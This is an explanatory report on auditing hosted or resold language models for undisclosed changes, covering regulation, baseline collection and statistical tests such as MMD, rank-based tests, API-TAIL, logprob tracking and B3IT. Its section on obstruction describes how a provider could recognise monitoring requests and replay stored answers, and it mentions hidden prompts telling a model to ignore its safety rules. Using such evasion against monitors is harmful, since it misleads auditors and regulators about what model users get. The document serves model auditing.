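Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a party that modifies a general-purpose model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than about a third of the computing power used to train the original, though this threshold is only indicative. If a Cursor employee was right that three quarters of Composer 2's training was Cursor's own, Cursor was far above that threshold. Most retraining is far below it. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens. Computing power rises roughly in line with the number of tokens, so retraining the model on ten million would use less than a millionth of the original amount, which could still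 be plenty to change what the model recommends. Changing the system prompt requires no training.

Anyone whose modification exceeds the threshold must document it for the authorities and for companies that build on the model, and publish a summary of the new training data. They do not have to publish a comparison of the model's answers before and after the modification.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Such a developer must publish a report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The report covers matters such as the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions on use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must add summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk.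 The law does not define "substantially modified", so the developer initially decides whether a retrained model needs a report. Even a complete report could omit a shift in the model's political slant or in the products it recommends. It is also uncertain whether a licensee that lightly retrains someone else's frontier model counts as its developer.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under the version that lawmakers passed in 2025, if a developer transferred all its intellectual property rights in a frontier model, the recipient took over its duties. A licence would not have triggered this rule, because the licensor keeps rights in the model. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed an amendment on 27 March 2026, and the text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* replaces the original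 article with a new one. A buyer therefore needs to check the new definitions to see who inherits the duties, because commentary from 2025 describes the old article.

An amendment brought New York's RAISE Act closer to California's law. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives the same threshold of 10^26 operations, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* gives the same revenue threshold for large developers. New York also requires a large developer to file a statement with the state's Department of Financial Services before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model there, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. The statement identifies the company and, if it is privately or closely held, gives information about its ownership.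 After a sale, this could help a regulator establish who controls the developer, but the statement contains nothing about how the model's answers have changed.

### An example of a baseline

Suppose a consumer group learns that a retailer will buy a popular shopping assistant in a month. The group can query the assistant through an endpoint that returns log probabilities, but it has no contract with the seller. It collects the following over two weeks.

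| Set | Prompts | Answers per prompt | Maximum tokens per answer | Total answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral passages to continue | 25 | 40 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Questions touching the retailer's interests | 40 | 100 | 300 | 4,000 |
| Matched questions about unrelated companies | 20 | 100 | 300 | 2,000 |
| Everyday tasks from real users | 20 | 20 | 1,000 | 400 |
| The letter "x", hourly, with logprobs | 1 | 336 | 16 | 336 |

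The group splits the first four sets equally between four sessions, including one at a weekend and one late at night. It publishes half the questions about the retailer and keeps the rest secret. With each answer it saves the model's full name, the group's own system prompt, the settings, the time, the account and the country.

The 7,736 answers come to at most about 2.3 million tokens. At $12 per million, the price Chauvin and colleagues used for GPT-4.1's output, the answers would cost about $27, plus a few dollars for the prompts. If the four sessions agree with one another and the group collects as many answers after the sale, the group should be able to detect a shift of about 20 points on a single question, or about 3 points on average across the 40 questions about the retailer.

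Before the sale, the group also writes down what will count as favouring the retailer and which comparisons it will make, so that it cannot choose the most striking result afterwards. It leaves a copy and a hash of every file with a solicitor.

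## Comparing a licensed or hosted copy with the original

When a company licenses or hosts a copy of a model, the original usually stays available, so an investigator can compare the two even if nobody saved a baseline. But two faithful copies rarely give identical answers, even when both always pick the most likely token. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) sent 100 questions to commercial hosts of two open models and ran the same models themselves. The hosts' outputs never matched theirs exactly. The investigator therefore has to sample answers from both the copy and the original and compare the distributions.

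### The two-sample test

Gao and colleagues call this task Model Equality Testing. If P is the output distribution of the reference, Q that of the copy, x a prompt and y an answer, the test has to decide between two hypotheses:

$$H_0:\ P(y\mid x)=Q(y\mid x)\ \text{for every prompt in the set}$$

$$H_1:\ P(y\mid x)\neq Q(y\mid x)\ \text{for at least one prompt}$$

There are far too many possible answers to compare their probabilities one by one. With Llama 3's vocabulary, the number of possible 50-token answers has more than 250 digits, and two samples of a few hundred answers may not have a single answer in common. Gao and colleagues therefore measure how similar the answers are. They use a kernel, a function that takes two answers and returns a similarity score. The one that worked best was the Hamming kernel, which counts the positions at which both answers have the same token:

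$$k(y,y')=\sum_{i=1}^{L}\mathbf{1}\{y_i=y'_i\}$$

L is the maximum length, and each term is 1 if the tokens match and 0 if they don't.

If the copy is faithful, its answers should resemble the reference's answers as much as the reference's answers resemble one another. The maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, measures how far this is from being true:

$$\widehat{\text{MMD}}=\bar{k}_{PP}+\bar{k}_{QQ}-2\,\bar{k}_{PQ}$$

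The first term is the average score for pairs of different reference answers, the second is the same average for the copy's answers, and the third is the average for pairs with one reference answer and one answer from the copy.

Suppose the reference answers a question with ABC and ABD, where each letter is a token, and the copy answers with AEC and AEF. The two reference answers match in two positions, and so do the copy's two answers, so the first two terms add up to 4. Of the four mixed pairs, ABC and AEC match in two positions and the others match in one, which gives an average of 1.25. The estimate is 4 − 2.5 = 1.5. (Published values are much smaller because Gao and colleagues scale the kernel so that an answer scores 1 against itself.)

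A permutation test shows whether 1.5 is large. If the copy is faithful, it makes no difference which model an answer came from, so the investigator can shuffle the labels and recalculate the estimate. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give an estimate at least as large as the real one. The three ways to divide the four answers into two pairs give estimates of 1.5, 0 and −1.5. Only the real grouping reaches 1.5, so the p-value is one in three, far above the usual cut-off of 0.05. Four answers to one question can never give a lower p-value, however different the models are. Ten answers from each model have 92,378 possible groupings, so the software tries a random selection, typically 500 or 1,000.

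With many prompts, the test compares answers only with other answers to the same prompt and averages the results. An investigator who can run the reference weights can skip the shuffling and instead draw pairs of samples from the reference alone to see how large the estimate gets by chance, as Gao and colleagues did in their main experiments.

### How much the test can detect

In each of those experiments, the models had to continue 25 prompts, which were 100-character fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages. With ten answers per prompt, power varied widely around the median of 77.4%. The table gives the power at a false-alarm rate of about 5% for some of the models Gao and colleagues tested.

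| Model | 8-bit weights | 4-bit weights | Watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 79% | 93% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8% | 100% | 62% |
| Llama 3 70B | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Mistral 7B | 30% | 89% | 72% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6% | 12% | 43% |

An 8-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B would nearly always pass the test, so a pass for that model is very weak evidence that the host serves the original precision. The test was also much worse at distinguishing 16-bit weights (fp16) from 32-bit ones. This matters less, because hosts commonly use 16-bit weights and few customers would object.

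Retraining is easier to detect. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 1,000 examples, and the test detected the change more than half the time after one pass through them, or 42 training steps. It always detected a swap for a different model, except within the Llama family, where it detected the swap about 75% of the time for some pairs.

The Hamming kernel can miss changes in how words are combined, because it depends only on how often each token appears at each position. Suppose the reference answers "Acme good" half the time and "Bolt bad" the other half, while the copy answers "Acme bad" and "Bolt good" equally often. The copy has reversed its opinion of both companies, but each word is as common in each position as before, so the true MMD is zero. Longer answers would probably differ in other ways too, but an investigator who cares about recommendations should count them directly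 as well as running a general test.

### The audit of 2024

In July and August 2024, Gao and colleagues audited 31 Llama endpoints from nine companies and flagged 11. To avoid penalising hosts for using 16-bit weights, they flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit version of Meta's model. They also used a stricter cut-off of 0.01, which reduces false alarms when testing many endpoints. At 0.05, an audit of 31 faithful endpoints would produce one or two false alarms on average.

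Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and several of Amazon's failed. Azure, Deepinfra and Together passed all of theirs. Together had disclosed using quantisation, so passing did not prove that a host ran unaltered weights. One of the three researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together, though the paper states that the company did not see the research or results before publication.

The results describe services as they were two years ago, and one host, Anyscale, closed its endpoints while the researchers were still collecting answers. The audit is still useful because it shows how hard it is to infer a cause from a failed test. In three sample answers about a book, Perplexity's endpoint always gave the same publisher and year, while the reference model's answers varied. A lower temperature could explain this, but Gao and colleagues had requested temperature 1, and the test cannot show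 what Perplexity did differently.

A copy can have a large maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) from the original without giving worse answers. On programming problems, differences in MMD explained only about 39% of the variation in differences in accuracy.

### Why an honest host can fail

A host can run exactly the right weights and still fail the test over a trivial difference, because the test compares whole services. For example, Hugging Face's endpoint for a Mistral model left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports that the MMD test flagged this endpoint every time, but only 21% of the time after the researchers restored the space.

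Formatting can also damage the answers themselves. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K2, a predecessor of the model behind Cursor's Composer 2, and other companies began hosting it. According to Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025), the model's performance varied between hosts and customers had no easy way to check it. Moonshot published test requests that check whether the model calls tools, such as a search engine, at the right moments and in the right format. The check sends these requests to a host and compares the responses with those from Moonshot's own service, according to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*.

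A developer ran the published weights on vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* reports that this produced 218 valid tool calls, compared with 1,286 from Moonshot's service. This was mainly because vLLM dropped a setting from the model's chat template, the instructions for laying out a conversation as text. Without it, the prompt lacked the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so the model often continued the user's text instead of replying. Fixing this and other problems raised the number of valid calls to about 1,000.

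Most of the remaining gap came from software in Moonshot's service that Moonshot had not released with the weights. This software prevents the model from calling a tool that the current request does not offer, but vLLM had no such restriction. "The original" can therefore mean the published weights or the developer's own service, and a faithful copy of the weights may behave differently from the service. An investigator should decide which one the copy is supposed to match before running a test.

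Moonshot later expanded the checks. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, released with the Kimi K2.6 model, attributes a significant portion of users' odd benchmark scores to wrong decoding settings, such as temperature. It also reports a widespread gap between outside hosts and the official service. The expanded checks first confirm that a host enforces the right settings, then test image reading, long mathematical answers, tool calls and programming. A full run took about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics chips each. Moonshot has an interest in the outcome because it competes with these hosts for customers, but it published most of the code, which lets others repeat the checks.

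These checks measure whether a copy can do the same work. A licensee could retrain Kimi to favour its own products and still pass all of them, so they are better at finding faulty hosting than at finding a change in the model's opinions.

### When a host swaps only some of the answers

A host can save money by sending some requests to a cheaper model and the rest to the one it advertises. This is called partial substitution, and the MMD test copes badly with it. MMD is the square of a distance between two averages. If a share ρ of the answers comes from the substitute, the distance shrinks in proportion to ρ and the MMD shrinks with its square:

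$$\text{MMD}_{\text{mixed}}=\rho^{2}\,\text{MMD}_{\text{full}}$$

When 20% of the answers are substituted, only 4% of the original signal remains. This fits what Cai and colleagues found when they mixed answers from Llama models with answers from 8-bit versions. When 20% of the answers came from the 8-bit version, the test flagged the mixture about 5% of the time, no more often than it would flag a faithful copy.

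Simpler methods are no better at detecting quantisation. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell the text of quantised models from that of the originals, but the classifiers were right only about 50% of the time, the same as guessing. Benchmark scores hardly changed either. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a general-knowledge test at its original precision and 77.8% at 8 bits. Asking the model its name usually reveals only its model family, and a host can change the reply with a system prompt.

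A dishonest host might also recognise an audit if it receives the same question ten times, and might answer with the genuine model. Zhu and colleagues designed a test that asks the host each question only once. The investigator needs the reference weights and runs them privately to produce 100 answers to each question. Each token in an answer is then ranked by how likely the reference model was to produce it at that position, with the most likely token ranked 1, the next ranked 2, and so on. An answer's score is the average logarithm of these ranks, so an answer made up of unlikely tokens scores higher.

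The investigator records the share of the 100 reference answers that score below the endpoint's answer, breaking ties at random. If both come from the same distribution, this share r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Over 100 questions, about ten should land in each tenth of the range. Zhu and colleagues measure departures from that even spread with the Cramér–von Mises statistic, in which the shares are first sorted from lowest to highest:

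$$W=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(r_i-\frac{i-0.5}{n}\right)^2+\frac{1}{12n}$$

The fraction inside the brackets is where the i-th share would fall if the n shares were evenly spread. A large total means the endpoint's answers are too typical, too unusual or otherwise unevenly spread.

With 100 queries per audit, this rank-based test usually beat MMD. Zhu and colleagues averaged each test's statistical power over every level of substitution from none to all. For a 4-bit version of Gemma 2 9B, the average was 0.39 for the rank-based test and 0.21 for MMD. Both tests largely missed 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral. Hidden system prompts that told the model to ignore its safety rules were much easier to detect, with averages of at least 0.86 for the rank-based test.

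Zhu and colleagues' test also detected LoRA retraining on 500 examples during the first pass through them. Chauvin and colleagues had found LoRA hard to detect, but they used a different model and training set-up, so the difficulty probably depends on how heavily the retrainer uses LoRA. Zhu and colleagues did not try their test against a host that knows how the test works.

### Allowing for unknown settings

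Both tests assume that the investigator knows the host's settings. Mei, Tian and colleagues drop this assumption in *API-TAIL*, a preprint published by the company TokenRhythm Technologies in October 2026. Their test looks for partial substitution by hosts that may use any of a range of legitimate settings. They reason that an honest change of settings shifts all the answers together, while a substitute model adds individual answers that stand out.

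The investigator collects one answer to each of 200 questions and runs the advertised model's weights over the text. At every token, the weights show how surprising the host's choice was, measured as the negative logarithm of its probability. Some positions are unpredictable for any model, so Mei and colleagues subtract the surprise the model would expect on average at that point. They add up the differences and divide by their expected spread:

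$$z(T)=\frac{\sum_t\left(s_t(T)-H_t(T)\right)}{\sqrt{\sum_t\sigma_t^2(T)}}$$

Here s is the actual surprise at token t, H is the expected surprise, σ² is its variance and T is the assumed temperature. If the model had two options for each token of a ten-token answer, with probabilities of 73% and 27%, the model itself would pick the less likely option 2.7 times on average. An answer containing the less likely option seven times would score about 3.1.

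The score depends on the temperature, which the host may not disclose. If the host used a higher temperature than the investigator assumed, every answer would look surprising. Mei and colleagues therefore try temperatures from 0.30 to 1.80 and choose the one that brings the sum of the 200 answers' scores closest to zero. This step also corrects for much of the effect of other settings, such as penalties for repeating words.

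The investigator then counts the answers that still score above 3. Even honest hosts produce a few, so the investigator needs a threshold. Mei and colleagues generated answers with the genuine weights under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, including different temperatures, penalties, levels of precision and a default system prompt. For each configuration, they found the count that honest audits exceed at most 5% of the time, and used the highest of these as the threshold. The threshold was between 5 and 8 answers out of 200, depending on the model and the type of request.

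On short answers from Qwen3.8-27B, the test flagged the developer's own endpoint in 27% of audits when it left out the penalties and in at most 3.5% when it included them. Across 26 endpoints that seemed to serve the right model with ordinary settings, the highest false-alarm rate was 6.9%. Mei and colleagues judged this from the providers' documentation and a short check that the endpoints applied the temperature setting, so nobody had confirmed which weights they ran.

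To measure how often the test catches a substitution, they mixed answers from cheaper models into answers from the advertised one. They tried 16 combinations of substitute, advertised model and request type. When 10% of the answers came from the substitute, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of the 16 combinations. An audit cost less than $0.16 in API charges and took two to eight minutes on one graphics chip.

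The three weaker results all involved Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the advertised model. On short answers, the test detected it 33% or 42% of the time, depending on who served it. On long answers from the developer's platform, Mei and colleagues detected it at most 7% of the time, even with 400 requests and 25% substitution. But when another provider served the same release, they detected it 69% of the time with 200 requests and 10% substitution.

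The older tests did far worse in this comparison. Mei and colleagues adapted the MMD and rank-based tests to tolerate the same range of settings, and neither detected any 10% substitution on short answers with 200 requests. For MMD, 200 requests allowed only two answers per prompt, but a separate check with ten answers per prompt also gave zero power, even at 25% substitution. These results come from the developers of a competing method, and nobody seems to have repeated them independently. They show how much power the older tests lose when they must tolerate unknown settings, but the tests can still work well when the settings are known.

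API-TAIL may be less suitable for a model that a licensee has retrained. None of the substitutes used to test it was a fine-tuned copy of the advertised model. If retraining makes every answer slightly different, the temperature step could attribute part of the change to an honest temperature setting. The test can also mistake a changed system prompt for substitution. When Mei and colleagues tested one endpoint whose provider openly added its own system prompt, API-TAIL flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones.

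### Choosing a test

The choice of method depends on what the investigator can access and wants to know. If they have only text from two endpoints, the MMD test with shuffled labels is the natural place to start, because it does not need the weights. It suits a closed model that both its developer and a cloud company offer.

Some newer methods look for model substitution without access to the weights. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) covers relays, which resell access to other companies' models. It profiles each model from a reference endpoint, including models from the Claude and GPT families, and estimates what share of the answers came from a substitute. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) tested how well a similar audit distinguishes a change of model from a change of settings. It flagged 78% of full model swaps and only 8% of small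 temperature changes, but also 61% of cases where the same model switched between minimal and high reasoning effort. An honest change to that setting could therefore look like a swap.

| What the investigator has | Question | Suitable test | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text from both services | Do the answers differ at all? | MMD with a permutation test | Flags changed settings as well as changed models |
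| Reference weights and the host's settings | Do the answers differ, without alerting the host? | Rank-based test | Weak against 8-bit copies; wrong settings cause false alarms |
| Reference weights, settings unknown | Does a cheaper model answer some requests? | API-TAIL | Can miss close relatives; untested on fine-tuned copies |
| A reference endpoint for a closed model | What share of requests goes to a substitute? | Relay audit | The reference endpoint may itself change |
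| Logprobs from the host, and the reference weights | Is there even a small difference? | Direct comparison of logprobs | Hosts return them for only the likeliest tokens, or not at all; hardware also shifts them |
| The developer's published test set | Does the copy work as well? | Moonshot's checks, for Kimi models | The host can recognise the prompts; opinions go untested |

Cai and colleagues found that checking log probabilities was the strongest of the software methods they compared. A cooperating host can also provide technical proof of which model it ran.

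Investigators should first try their chosen test on two services that they expect to behave the same, such as their own copy of the original weights and a second copy running on different software. If the test flags that pair, it is too sensitive to how the model is run, and flagging the licensee's copy would be weak evidence that the model had changed. Investigators should also check that both services receive the same prompt. Gao and colleagues compared the number of prompt tokens the hosts reported with their own count, and found that the standard template for Llama 3.1 added the current date, while the hosts' versions apparently did not.

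If the copy still fails, the investigator can ask the licensee for its system prompt and settings, apply them to the original and run the test again. If the difference disappears, the settings are enough to explain it. If it remains, retraining or substitution becomes more likely, although the licensee may have left something out.

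## Watching one service for a change over time

If a service keeps its name and address through a sale, an investigator can send it the same request every hour and watch for a shift in the answers. The requests have to be cheap, because there will be thousands a year. The threshold for reporting a change also has to be strict, because an ordinary statistical test run that often will raise hundreds of false alarms a year.

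### Tracking logprobs

Chauvin and colleagues cut the request down to almost nothing. They send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply and record the logprobs of the likeliest tokens. Since logprobs fluctuate a little even when nothing has changed, they repeat the request and average each token's logprob. They then compare the averages from two periods:

$$S=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left|\bar a_i-\bar b_i\right|$$

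Here m is the number of different tokens that appeared in either period, and the two barred terms are token i's average logprob in the earlier and later periods. Suppose three tokens had averages of −0.40, −1.60 and −2.90 before a sale and −0.55, −1.35 and −2.90 after it. S is then (0.15 + 0.25 + 0)/3 = 0.133. The most likely token's probability fell from 67% to 58%, and the second most likely token's rose from 20% to 26%.

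A permutation test, which shuffles the requests between the two periods, shows whether 0.133 is more than the usual fluctuation. Services return only the top few tokens, so a token may be missing from some replies. Chauvin's team give a missing token the lowest logprob in that reply, since its actual logprob cannot be higher.

The effects of retraining rarely stay within one subject, so a meaningless prompt could reveal retraining on medical questions, for example. The longest of the 16 prompts the team tried, at 33 tokens, did only about one percentage point better than "x".

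### How small a change it can detect

To measure sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark, TinyChange. They took five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights and made 58 altered versions of each, 290 in all. They fine-tuned some, fully or with LoRA, on 1 to 512 real conversations. In others they deleted some of the weights or added random noise to them. They also mixed their test requests with simulated traffic from other users, so that the logprobs would fluctuate as they do on a real service.

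They evaluated each method by its AUC, the probability that the method gives a higher score to a changed model than to an unchanged one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1.

| Method | AUC | 95% confidence interval | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 | 0.864 to 0.958 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | 0.802 to 0.944 | $332 |
| Gao and colleagues' MMD test | 0.670 | 0.612 to 0.731 | $146 |

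The costs assume one answer to each prompt every hour at GPT-4.1's prices. The first two confidence intervals overlap a lot, so the benchmark does not establish that logprob tracking is much more accurate overall than the algebra questions. But logprob tracking is over 2,000 times cheaper and much better at finding the smallest changes. It reliably detected the deletion of one weight in 1,024, the smallest fraction tested. For reliable detection, the algebra questions needed one weight in 16 to be deleted, and the MMD test needed half.

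The exception was LoRA, which moves the weights much less. On the small Qwen model, full fine-tuning moved them about 3,000 times as far as LoRA did after one step and 250 times as far after 256 steps. Chauvin and colleagues attribute this gap to the fact that LoRA builds its update to each table of weights from two much narrower tables, which limits the directions in which the weights can move (to eight, in this experiment).

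That is probably not the whole explanation, because the limit stayed the same while the gap narrowed. The LoRA versions also changed only the model's attention layers, whereas full fine-tuning changed the whole model. Both used the same very low learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, and people who use LoRA tend to choose a higher one. A licensee who retrained a model with LoRA thoroughly enough to change its recommendations might therefore be easier to catch than the benchmark suggests, but a logprob record that shows no change does not prove that no such retraining took place.

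### Unannounced changes on real services

Chauvin and colleagues used this method for their survey of 189 endpoints, sending hourly requests to ten providers for more than four months. They could not know when a provider had really changed something, so they set strict criteria for flagging a change. For each hour, they calculated S between the 24 requests before it and the 24 after. They flagged a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. The second condition kept naturally erratic endpoints from being flagged constantly.

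An S of 1.0 means that the tokens' probabilities typically rose or fell by a factor of about 2.7. The shift of 0.133 in the example above is far below that, so the 37 suspected changes probably leave out many small ones, including the kind that the method detected in the laboratory. But some of the 37 may not be separate events, since two of them showed up on both the free and the paid endpoint for the same model.

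The changes were spread unevenly across providers. Fireworks' endpoints each changed about 2.2 times a year, while OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed no changes. At the study's average rate, OpenAI's endpoints would have shown about six.

Of the 37 changes, 34 affected models with openly published weights, partly because most of the monitored endpoints served such models. The open models also changed more often, about 1.1 times a year compared with about 0.3 for closed ones, if all the endpoints of OpenAI, xAI and Azure are counted as closed and the rest as open. Anyone can check the published weights, but a host can still change how it runs them.

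The survey is good evidence that output distributions shift without notice, but because none of the changes were confirmed, it is much weaker evidence about how often anyone changes the model itself.

### When the service returns only text

Most endpoints do not return logprobs. For these, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin and colleagues, ICML 2026) presents *B3IT* (Black-Box Border Input Tracking). The method uses border inputs, which are prompts where two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely first token of the answer.

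Suppose the two leading tokens have logits of 10.00 and 9.99 and every other token's logit is far lower. At temperature 1, the first token comes up 50.2% of the time. If retraining raises the second logit by 0.05, the first token's share drops to 49.0%, and an investigator would need about 25,000 answers from each version to detect the difference reliably. At a temperature of 0.01, the same change lowers the first token's share from 73% to 2%, which an investigator could detect with a handful of answers.

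The paper proves a general version of this. With two candidate tokens, its measure of how much each answer reveals about a small change comes down to

$$\text{SNR}^2=\frac{p(1-p)\,\delta^2}{T^2}$$

where p is the first token's probability at temperature T and δ is the amount by which the change shifts the gap between the two logits. If the tokens are tied, p stays at one half, so the measure grows without limit as the temperature approaches zero. If one token is ahead, p approaches 1 so quickly that the measure shrinks to nothing. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.1 makes a tied prompt 100 times more informative by this measure, but makes a prompt with a gap of 1 between the logits about 43 times less informative.

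Exact ties are fairly common in practice, although they should be almost impossible because logits can take any value. The paper attributes them to rounding and to small fluctuations between requests. To find them, the investigator sends short random prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeps those that produce more than one answer. The search took fewer than 1,500 requests on most of the services where it succeeded. The investigator then sends each chosen prompt 50 times to record how often each token comes up.

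After that, each check sends five prompts three times each. A prompt that is still perfectly tied between two answers will give the same answer all three times in a quarter of checks, so one such result is weak evidence of a change. The probability that five perfectly tied prompts all do this by chance is about one in 1,000.

On a version of TinyChange with nine models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. The MMD test, which the researchers also adapted to run at temperature 0, scored 0.61 at a similar cost, and reaching 0.88 cost $67 a year. B3IT detected a single step of full fine-tuning with an AUC of 0.87.

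The researchers searched for border inputs on 131 commercial endpoints, covering 78 models from 34 providers. They tried 1,000 prompts and found at least one border input on 73% of the endpoints. Doubling the number of prompts and including models that must write out their reasoning before answering raised this to 78%. Two endpoints hid that reasoning, so the researchers could not see the first token.

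They had earlier monitored a separate group of 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days. To avoid false alarms, they counted a change only if the answers had been close to the reference for at least four days and then differed from it for at least four more. Eight endpoints changed by this rule, or about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year. This is nearly three times the rate in the logprob survey, but eight is a small number, and the endpoints and rules were different.

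Together AI's public changelog explains one of the eight. On 29 January 2026, the company redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to a different one with 14 billion. The paper suggests that two changes to a DeepSeek model on Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud might be related to a similar redirection at Together, but this is a guess, because the three are separate companies.

Border inputs work because a small change breaks the tie, so the investigator has to search for new ones after a real change. A border input for one model was also hardly more likely than any other prompt to be a border input for a different model.

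*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes Stability Monitor, a system that avoids this by using the same natural-language prompts for every endpoint. It collects 800 short answers at a time, converts each into a list of numbers that represents its content, and compares the answers from two periods much as the MMD test does. Stability Monitor needs far more requests than B3IT, but it doesn't need logprobs or a low temperature, and its prompts remain usable after a change.

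### Setting an alarm for repeated tests

A 5% false-alarm rate may be acceptable for a single comparison. An hourly monitor makes 8,760 comparisons a year, so it would raise

$$8{,}760\times 0.05=438$$

false alarms a year on average. Across 189 endpoints there would be nearly 83,000. They would tend to arrive in clusters, because consecutive comparisons share most of their data, and a cluster looks even more like a real change.

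The simplest remedy is to divide the acceptable false-alarm rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a year to 5%, each hourly test would need a p-value below about 0.0000057. A permutation test with 1,000 shuffles cannot produce a p-value that small. With only ten requests from each period, even a test that tries all 92,378 possible groupings cannot do so.

An investigator can often avoid this problem by testing less often. If the sale closes on a known date, the investigator might plan three comparisons with the baseline, after a day, a week and a month, and use a cut-off of 1.7% for each. Continuous monitoring is still useful in case the new owner waits longer to change the model, but it needs a different kind of cut-off.

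In *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter, He and colleagues (2024) treat the evidence as winnings from a series of bets. The investigator starts with an imaginary $1 and bets that the model has changed, at odds that would be fair if it had not. If it has not changed, no betting strategy can be expected to make money, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most one in 20. The investigator can therefore check the total after every answer, for as long as they like, and raise an alarm at $20, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm over the whole period.

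Suppose two tokens, A and B, used to come up equally often on a border input, and the investigator suspects that the model now prefers A. Each A multiplies the money by 1.5 and each B halves it, which is a fair bet if the tokens are still equally likely. In that case, the money will usually shrink. If the model now always answers A, the money passes $20 at the eighth answer.

Richter and colleagues propose betting on a score for one kind of behaviour, such as how toxic an answer is. A small neural network learns from past answers how to place the bets. The investigator can set a tolerance so that the bets succeed only if the scores have shifted by more than a chosen amount. The method could help after a handover, when a trivial change in hosting is likely and a regulator cares only about one behaviour, such as how warmly an assistant describes its owner's products.

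They tested the method by fine-tuning away the safety training of three open models and saving ten versions of each along the way. It detected even the least altered versions almost 80% of the time within 2,000 answers, with a false alarm rate below 5%. The method compares answers from the old and new versions, so it requires either a good set of saved answers from the old version or a surviving copy of it.

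Leshin and colleagues accumulate evidence in a related way. In a trial with hourly checks, their system detected a new model, a new version, a change of serving software and quantisation at the next check. Detecting a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 checks, because each check added only a little evidence.

The choice of periods to compare also matters. The logprob survey compared each day with the next, which works well for sudden changes but can miss gradual ones. If an operator shifted the average logprobs by 0.05 a day for a month, neighbouring days would look similar, but the total shift would be 1.5. Comparing every new period with a fixed baseline from before the handover would catch this.

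| Method | What the service must allow | Requests | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | Logprobs and very short answers | One an hour | Few services return logprobs |
| B3IT | Temperature near 0 and a visible first token | 15 per check | Needs new prompts after each change |
| Stability Monitor | Text | 800 per check | Many more requests |
| Betting on behaviour scores | Text, plus answers from the old version | Hundreds or more in total | Misses any behaviour it does not score |

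### How a provider can obstruct monitoring

A provider can make these methods unusable without acting dishonestly. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, are a common obstacle. Users in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quote an error message stating that reasoning models do not support logprobs, although one user still got some from GPT-5.1.

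Customers are also losing the ability to set the temperature. Anthropic's own API rejects non-default temperatures for its newer models, while OpenRouter ignores any temperature that a customer requests for Claude Opus 4.7. Ignoring the setting can mislead an investigator more than rejecting it would, because someone who asked for temperature 0 would get answers at the default temperature. Many prompts would then appear to be border inputs, and the extreme sensitivity that B3IT relies on would be missing. An investigator can check for this quickly by asking an open-ended question several times at temperature 0. If the answers vary widely from the first few words, the service is probably ignoring the setting.

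A provider could also deliberately evade the monitor by recognising its requests and either answering them as before or repeating stored old answers. A request containing only "x", sent every hour from the same account, is easy to recognise.

Chauvin and colleagues argue that such tricks would create inconsistencies elsewhere, and that being caught would damage a provider more than an undisclosed update would. That seems plausible for a large company with a reputation to protect, but less so for an obscure reseller. A cheap precaution is to run a second monitor that sends ordinary-looking questions from another account. If those answers shift while the answer to "x" does not change, the provider may be treating the monitor differently, though there are also innocent explanations.

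### What an alarm leaves open

An alarm shows when a service changed but little about why, so identifying the cause takes other evidence. On one of Chutes' endpoints, the returned tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, which Chauvin and colleagues attributed to a superficial change in how the service converted tokens to text. When Stability Monitor flagged Parasail's copy of a Kimi model in December 2025, the company confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. The alarm for Together's Mistral endpoint came from a complete change of model. The investigators learned the causes of the last two changes from the companies.

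Some services change so often that an alarm hardly means anything. When Leshin and colleagues monitored the same Kimi model on several hosts in November 2025, nearly every check of DeepInfra's endpoint raised an alarm, while checks of Moonshot's own endpoint raised none. An investigator who began watching DeepInfra's endpoint on the day of a sale would have found a change straight away and might have blamed the buyer. A few weeks of monitoring before the handover would show whether alarms are normal for that service.

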